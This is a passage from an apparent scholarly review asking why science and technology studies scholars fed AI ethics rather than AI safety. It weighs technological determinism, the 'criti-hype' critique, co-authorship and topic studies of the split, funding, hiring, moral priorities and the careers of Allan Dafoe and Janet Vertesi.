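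One manifesto cannot represent a whole movement, and people who write manifestos to stir others to action tend to make the stakes sound as stark as possible. A bigger problem is that the definition of determinism is too broad. MIRI's warning is conditional, and if "this will happen unless we act" counts as determinism, almost everyone who wants change is a determinist, and the word no longer distinguishes AI risk scholars from their critics. Oldenburg and Papyshev apply it even to the European Union's AI Act, on the grounds that officials who sort systems into fixed risk categories assume they can know the risks in advance.

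Their comparison is more useful on the question of who should decide. MIRI looks to governments acting together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR to marginalised communities, which may refuse to build a system at all. All three think people can affect the outcome, but each distrusts the others' choice of who should decide.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would replace these visions with a pragmatic approach, in which regulators watch what AI systems do and adjust the rules. This suits harms that people can detect and repair, such as a biased hiring program. It offers much less to someone who thinks the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to adjust afterwards.

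A larger study, by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), covers 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found by searching two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024. They report that almost none of the papers discussed the material, economic or political conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment and server farms. Most took the growth of capabilities as given, which Bareis and colleagues call a technological determinist worldview. One of the papers, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The charge of determinism fits this paper well because it makes claims about what will be built, when, and with what consequences.

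The finding about missing conditions is a serious criticism, because the supply of chips and money affects when anyone can build more capable AI. But a writer can leave out investment without claiming that it makes no difference. Bareis and colleagues also excluded books and blogs, although they note that such writing dominates the debate. Their sample therefore leaves out *Superintelligence* and the detailed forecasts of computing power, though it includes a proposal to create robot "heirs" to humanity. They also sometimes blur the camps, as when they credit Andreessen with helping to bring the existential risk agenda into American policy, although he lists existential risk in his manifesto among the ideas he is fighting.

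Determinist language also appears outside writing about extinction risk. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined prominent public statements of values for AI, including those of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. They used frame analysis to look for assumptions that make some questions easier to ask than others. They found that the statements used some of the critics' language, but within a narrow, technologically determinist view in which experts are in charge. The statements covered how to design AI well, but rarely whether to build a given system.

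One would expect this from organisations that build AI, and a short list of principles leaves little room to question whether AI should be built. So Greene and colleagues provide good evidence about how the industry adopted ethics, but little about what academic critics of AI believe. They are academic critics themselves, and they object to the same assumption that Müller and Spielkamp find in warnings about superintelligence, which is that AI is coming regardless. A company can make that assumption whether it talks about fairness or extinction.

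### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, thinks that critics often help the companies they attack. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about what its product can do but presents them as frightening rather than hopeful. A firm that boasts of being able to change people's behaviour may welcome a professor's warning about its powers of persuasion. The argument applies easily to warnings about superintelligence, as the Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* pointed out. But Vinsel was also writing about his own colleagues, since a scholar who warns that algorithms will soon control every part of working life has accepted companies' claims too.

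Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024, according to the summary in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. He complained that academics who say they care about harm and injustice keep studying the latest heavily promoted technology, which few people use yet and cannot be causing much of the harm. He said they would do more good by starting with what is hurting people now. If he is right, critics who believe that society can shape technology have still let the industry set their research topics.

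The idea of criti-hype applies only when the claims critics repeat are hype. A critic who repeated an AI company's predictions in 2021 took a great deal on trust, but some predictions that sounded like advertising then, such as machines doing original mathematics, have since come true. A critic who dismissed those predictions avoided giving the companies free publicity but misjudged what they could build. Critics therefore have to test each claim about capability separately, because a company's wish for people to believe a claim doesn't show whether it is true.

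## Why STS fed AI ethics rather than AI safety

Of the academics who object to describing AI as inevitable, many work in AI ethics and few in AI safety. One explanation is that STS scholars would not join a field that seemed to take the arrival of advanced AI for granted. This is a causal claim, so quotations from either side can't establish it. It implies that if AI risk scholars had always written about AI as something people could choose not to build, more STS scholars would have worked with them. But differences in methods, moral priorities, funders and employers could also have kept the two communities apart.

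### What STS gave to AI ethics

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, name STS as one of the sources of AI ethics, along with critical theory, machine ethics and research on algorithmic bias. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory and to a community that formed around existential risk.

A good example of the influence is the work of Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Their team included a legal scholar, two computer scientists and Janet Vertesi, a sociologist trained in STS, and they presented the paper at a computing conference on fairness. They argued that researchers who wanted to make machine learning fair were treating fairness as a property of a program, when it belongs to the court or company that uses the program. They described five "abstraction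 traps" that follow from this mistake:

- In the framing trap, researchers fail to model the whole system in which they want fairness.
- In the portability trap, they reuse a tool designed for one social setting in another, where it misleads people or harms them.
- In the formalism trap, they take a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political argument.
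- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- In the solutionism trap, they never consider that the best solution may not involve technology.

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the framing trap with the risk scores that many American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Suppose a developer tests a scoring tool on two groups of 100 defendants and adjusts it until it recommends detaining 30 people in each. Judges don't have to follow these recommendations. If they accept every recommendation to detain in one group and overrule half of them in the other, they jail 30 people from the first group and only 15 from the second, so the developer's promise of equal treatment holds only for the scores.

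The remedy comes from the sociologist John Law, who called designing the human and technical parts of a system together "heterogeneous engineering". The developer would have to study how judges respond to scores, and then check whether the judges' decisions are fair as well as the tool's recommendations. This is harder than checking the scores alone, and Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can include everything. They ask designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge, and to state what their guarantee of fairness covers.

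"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" uses Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle to explain the formalism trap. ProPublica judged a program that predicts reoffending by whether its errors fell equally on Black and white defendants. The program's maker replied that the scores were equally accurate for both. These two social groups interpreted fairness differently, and there is no mathematical way to choose between their interpretations. If computer scientists adopt one definition and announce that they have solved the problem, they achieve rhetorical closure without giving the defendants any say.

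Selbst and colleagues also reject the idea that technology advances by itself along a set path. They criticised fair machine learning researchers for starting from the technology and so never asking whether anyone should build it. STS scholars had found an assumption close to determinism inside AI ethics, and responded by joining the field and trying to change it. So the same assumption in AI safety can't fully explain why they stayed away from that field.

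*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) used the five traps to compare fair machine learning with AI safety and with research on robots that work around people. It associated fair machine learning with a fear of inequality, AI safety with a fear of extinction, and the robotics research with a fear of accidents. Fair machine learning researchers engaged actively with criticism from STS, and were increasingly willing to discuss cases where it was best not to build a system at all, such as facial recognition by the police. AI safety researchers thought about society on a larger scale than most engineers did, but seldom examined their own assumptions or the history of their field. They considered ripple effects only in a narrow, mathematical way.

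This comparison is based on a reading of each field's literature. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped make it, is an exception to it, since he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Measuring the split

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Only 9.5 percent of these contained both safety and ethics terms.

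Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written papers together and reported that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same community. Yet 51 percent of the authors in this network, which includes only people with at least two papers, had used both safety and ethics terms. In the same study, 73.5 percent of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the communities, that implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, are within a community. This calculation has no separate category for authors who do both kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out or assigned each of them to one community, which helps explain how so many authors could use both sets of terms while so few links crossed between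 communities.

The labelling method also raises the 83.1 percent. A joint paper both links its authors and counts towards each author's label, so linked authors are more likely to share a label. If two equally large communities mixed freely and joint papers didn't affect the labels, about half the links would fall within a community. Because joint papers do affect them, the right baseline is higher than half, but nobody knows by how much. The 51 percent may also be too high, since a single stray term in one paper is enough to label an author as mixed.

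The abstract also attributes more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. Of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author, 88.1 percent pass through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of this concentration therefore exists because a few prolific people have written with almost everybody, and it is weak evidence about how safety and ethics relate. In a more informative test, chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random, so the gap is real but fairly modest.

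All of these authors published at conferences on machine learning, language processing or AI ethics. STS scholars publish mainly in journals and books, and many AI safety researchers post their work on forums. The study therefore leaves out the people who are probably furthest apart, and mostly describes relations among computer scientists.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared topics instead of authors. It covered 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of its two authors read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and up to three remedies.

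Discrimination was the most common concern in the ethics papers. The safety papers were more often about systems that their designers had specified badly or could not monitor. Ethics researchers often used participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to study or design it, while safety researchers hardly used them. These methods are close to those of STS, so their near absence from safety research is indirect evidence that STS had little influence on AI safety.

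The two fields also overlapped substantially, with researchers in both working on explaining models' decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The wording of their papers grew more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the language of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools, which make prose more uniform, may be part of the reason. They left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which applies social science to safety problems. STS and AI safety are most likely to meet in that work, so their results may overstate the divide.

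Neither study measured researchers' beliefs about determinism. A fairness researcher may think that AI is unstoppable while a safety researcher campaigns for a ban, and a study of topics or co-authors would not show this. Roytburg and Miller infer from the overlap in topics that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That may be right, but people can work on the same topic and disagree about their basic assumptions. A better test would be to survey authors on each of the four claims about AI, then check whether their answers predict their collaborators better than their employers and funders do.

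### How AI safety built its own community

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, outside any university and more than a decade before computer scientists held their first workshops on fairness. The AI safety and AI ethics communities began separately and never merged.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics dismissed AI safety as fringe until recently. People who wanted to work on it went to companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, or to non-profits that could move faster than a university. They posted their results on LessWrong, an online forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that such researchers had told him they did not publish at machine learning conferences because everyone they wanted to reach already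 worked with them, they did not know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy.

AI safety researchers were also isolated from other computer scientists. Transformer reports that specialists in language processing complain about newcomers from AI safety who study the inner workings of models and rediscover existing methods. These specialists have no doctrine against determinism, so something else must explain the distance. AI safety researchers' lack of contact with sociologists is less surprising if they had little contact even with people who study the same models.

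In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. "Epistemic culture" is the STS scholar Karin Knorr Cetina's term for the way a group of experts produces knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who finds her education, career and colleagues in one network: she reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, chooses a career in AI safety, takes a job at an AI company and spends her evenings reading research on the community's forums.

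People can join that network without an STS department, and STS scholars have no obvious way into it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, repeats the warning in Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography that the field's members rely heavily on trust and reputation and could all come to think alike. But the ethnography doesn't cleanly separate institutions from ideas, because forecasting is one of the four activities that hold the community together. People therefore learn to reason from trends, a practice critics call determinist, as they become members.

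Ahmed and colleagues contributed to knowledge about AI safety researchers but not to their research, as is common in STS work on AI safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, applies another STS concept, the "boundary object", to the word "safety". A boundary object is something that several groups can use together even though each understands it differently. In the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, safety included protection from discrimination and from misuse of personal data, while in California's bill SB 1047 it mainly meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could be safe by either definition and unsafe by the other. Wang's analysis would help an official drafting a law, but it offers little to an engineer trying to stop a model from deceiving its users.

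Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that nobody has studied the AI ethics community in comparable depth. This omission is strange by the standards of STS. A sociologist who followed Bloor's rule of explaining all beliefs in the same way would also ask how AI ethicists recruit students, who pays for their research and what they take for granted.

### The need for systems to study

STS scholars usually study a technology by watching people use it or reading the records of those who made it. Perhaps they contributed more to AI ethics than to AI safety because only AI ethics gave them something to study. In the mid-2010s judges, police forces and employers were already using algorithms, while the systems that worried Bostrom did not exist. If this explanation is right, STS scholars will probably become more involved in AI safety as capable systems spread.

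Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this explanation in *Studying People to Study AI*. They asked 93 safety and ethics researchers how useful it would be to study people, for example by testing a safeguard with users, compared with other methods, such as running an automated benchmark. For a serious existing danger, researchers with a sociotechnical background rated human studies 0.74 points higher than other methods. For a serious future danger, such as human extinction, the difference fell to 0.41. Among technical researchers, the difference in the fitted model was 0.42 for the existing danger and 0.09 for the future one.

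In Bo and colleagues' survey, even people who favour human studies saw less use for them before the harm had happened. But the researchers' training mattered about as much as the timing of the danger. The survey is an imperfect guide to STS, because "human studies" includes laboratory experiments, which are quite unlike a history or an ethnography. It also recruited mainly through a conference that tries to bring safety and ethics together, so the researchers who care least about the other side probably did not take part.

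Since the release of ChatGPT, some researchers have combined the two approaches. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that developers test what a model can do, how people behave when they use it, and what happens when it spreads through society. That year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House *Blueprint*, called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety in *Science*. Both papers appeared after millions of people had begun using language models, as this explanation predicts.

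STS scholars can study a technology before it arrives if someone funds the work, as they did with nanotechnology. In 2005 the US National Science Foundation funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, where researchers studied the possible effects of a technology that was still mostly in laboratories. They interviewed scientists, wrote scenarios and asked members of the public what they wanted. STS scholars could have done similar work on advanced AI in 2010, when a few dozen people were already making forecasts about it.

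### Whose harm comes first

Bristow and colleagues distinguish the two camps by their moral priorities, though they warn that these are stereotypes that many people fit only partly. In their account, AI safety researchers mainly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethicists prioritize the people who already bear the heaviest burdens. STS scholars often care about who gains and who loses power from a technology, so AI ethics would have attracted them more whatever they believed about determinism.

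If moral priorities mattered more than determinism, AI ethicists would object even to AI safety campaigns that treat the future as open. They did object to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, which more than 30,000 people signed. They criticised it for dwelling on speculative risks and neglecting the harm that companies were already doing. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "stochastic parrots" co-authors made this complaint in a published reply, which also objected to the idea that society must adapt to a technological future that someone else has already settled. They were accusing people who wanted to pause AI training of a kind of determinism, which suggests that the charge partly expressed a disagreement about priorities and power.

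Moral priorities can't be the whole explanation, because STS scholars have studied catastrophic technologies before. MacKenzie spent years studying nuclear missiles. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for people to intervene. AI safety researchers could use such work. But nuclear weapons and reactors were already known to be dangerous, while many STS scholars doubt that AI could ever escape human control.

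Bristow and colleagues think this doubt is one of the deepest differences between the camps. Severin Field found a similar difference among AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe.) Field's 111 respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool humans can control and one that saw it as an agent humans might not be able to control. While 78 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

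This disagreement is about how AI would behave once it was built, so a person could join either cluster without believing that AI is inevitable. Field's survey can't show whether familiarity makes people more worried or worried people read more about the subject. It also covered AI experts, not STS scholars. Still, it suggests that some of the disagreement comes from people who have never encountered the other side's arguments. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) similarly attributes the apparent conflict between the two fields mostly to misunderstandings, particularly the idea that they compete for a fixed amount of attention and money.

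### Money, venues and employers

The two fields drew attention and money from different sources. According to Transformer, American government agencies have had little interest in funding AI safety, so most organisations in the field depend on donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, spent more than $205 million on preparing for transformative AI in roughly the two years after January 2024. The magazine discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

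If funding was decisive, STS scholars should join AI research wherever a funder asks for them, as they did in nanotechnology. Bo and colleagues interviewed one researcher who helps review grant applications and has noticed funders becoming more open to sociotechnical work on AI. Cost also matters. Another interviewee had to drop a planned $300,000 study of people after losing a grant, while a third estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

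Fear of losing funding can also discourage criticism. When Cremer and Kemp published the first version of *Democratising Risk*, they reported that senior colleagues had privately warned them that criticising the movement's leading figures could cost them funding. They published it anyway, while both worked at existential risk institutes, so AI risk scholarship was not closed to people with views close to those of STS. But such a warning might have led a young researcher without a permanent post to choose another topic.

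STS scholars who wanted to write about fairness also had somewhere to publish. Workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency began in the mid-2010s and grew into a conference that accepted papers by lawyers and sociologists as well as computer scientists. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and a post on LessWrong would have done little to help a sociologist get an academic job.

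AI safety's growth outside universities does not fully explain why it missed STS. The exceptions fit this explanation quite well, since Gilbert worked at Berkeley, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. But Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and its research drew far more on philosophy than on STS. AI ethics also grew partly outside universities. When they wrote about abstraction traps, Andrew Selbst and danah boyd worked at Data & Society, an independent research institute, and boyd was also at Microsoft Research.

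Hiring explains more of this split than location does. Data & Society and Microsoft Research employed social scientists who study technology, while the early AI safety organisations mostly wanted mathematicians, programmers and philosophers. People then collaborated with their colleagues and trained students like themselves. This would have kept STS out of AI safety even without a dispute over determinism.

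However, beliefs may have affected the hiring and funding. A donor who thinks AI is inevitable will pay for engineers who can make it safe, and see less point in funding histories of how people shaped other technologies. If Cremer and Kemp were right that effective altruists saw little value in trying to control technology, this view influenced who received the money.

### How much determinism explains

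Allan Dafoe's career is the best evidence that determinism kept STS scholars and AI risk researchers apart. He became interested in determinism as an undergraduate, while wondering how to steer history in a good direction. His department at Cornell, where Trevor Pinch taught, dismissed his questions as determinist, and he eventually took his doctorate in political science at Berkeley. He worked on great-power politics and peace before founding the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars had since done little work on such questions, which he called a real loss for the history of technology.

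Janet Vertesi earned her doctorate in STS at Cornell in 2009 and later contributed to AI ethics by co-writing the paper on abstraction traps. The same leading department discouraged a student who later helped create AI governance. This is what one would expect if views on determinism sorted people into the two fields.

Two careers are weak evidence, however. Dafoe did not say that he left Cornell because of this disagreement, and he was recalling events from some twenty years earlier. His centre was open to other social scientists. The people he mentions from its early years include the political scientist Robert Trager and the economist Anton Korinek. Both disciplines have methods for studying competition and incentives, the centre's main interests. Dafoe's experience therefore supports a narrower explanation, that AI governance recruited from the social sciences whose questions were on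 the same scale as its own.

If determinism were the main barrier, STS scholars should have been drawn to people in AI safety who think governments or companies can stop or slow AI, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Grace. Their work has brought few STS scholars into AI safety. Matthijs Maas's research on restraint shows that someone can study contingency and catastrophic AI risk together, but he is a legal scholar.

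Bristow and colleagues think the two camps view human agency differently. In their account, AI ethicists hold developers responsible for what they build, while AI safety researchers tend to think that competition and geopolitics limit what developers can do. But they also list this among the many questions on which disagreements don't match the division between the camps. They offer no figures, and nobody can say how much the camps differ on this until someone surveys researchers in both fields.

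On the present evidence, determinism looks like a contributing cause but not the main one. Separate employers, funders and venues explain more, because they also account for AI safety's distance from other computer scientists. Moral priorities and doubts about runaway AI help explain why criticism continued even when AI safety researchers called for a pause. The charge of determinism then gave each side a reason not to read the other, since STS scholars could dismiss AI forecasts as an error their field had refuted long ago, and AI risk scholars could dismiss STS as unwilling to discuss trends.

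Of the four claims about AI, the one about timing probably did more to separate the fields than the claim that someone will build what is possible. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. An ethnography or a history can take five years or more. A funder who expects AGI that soon has little reason to commission one, even if she is sure people could still stop it.
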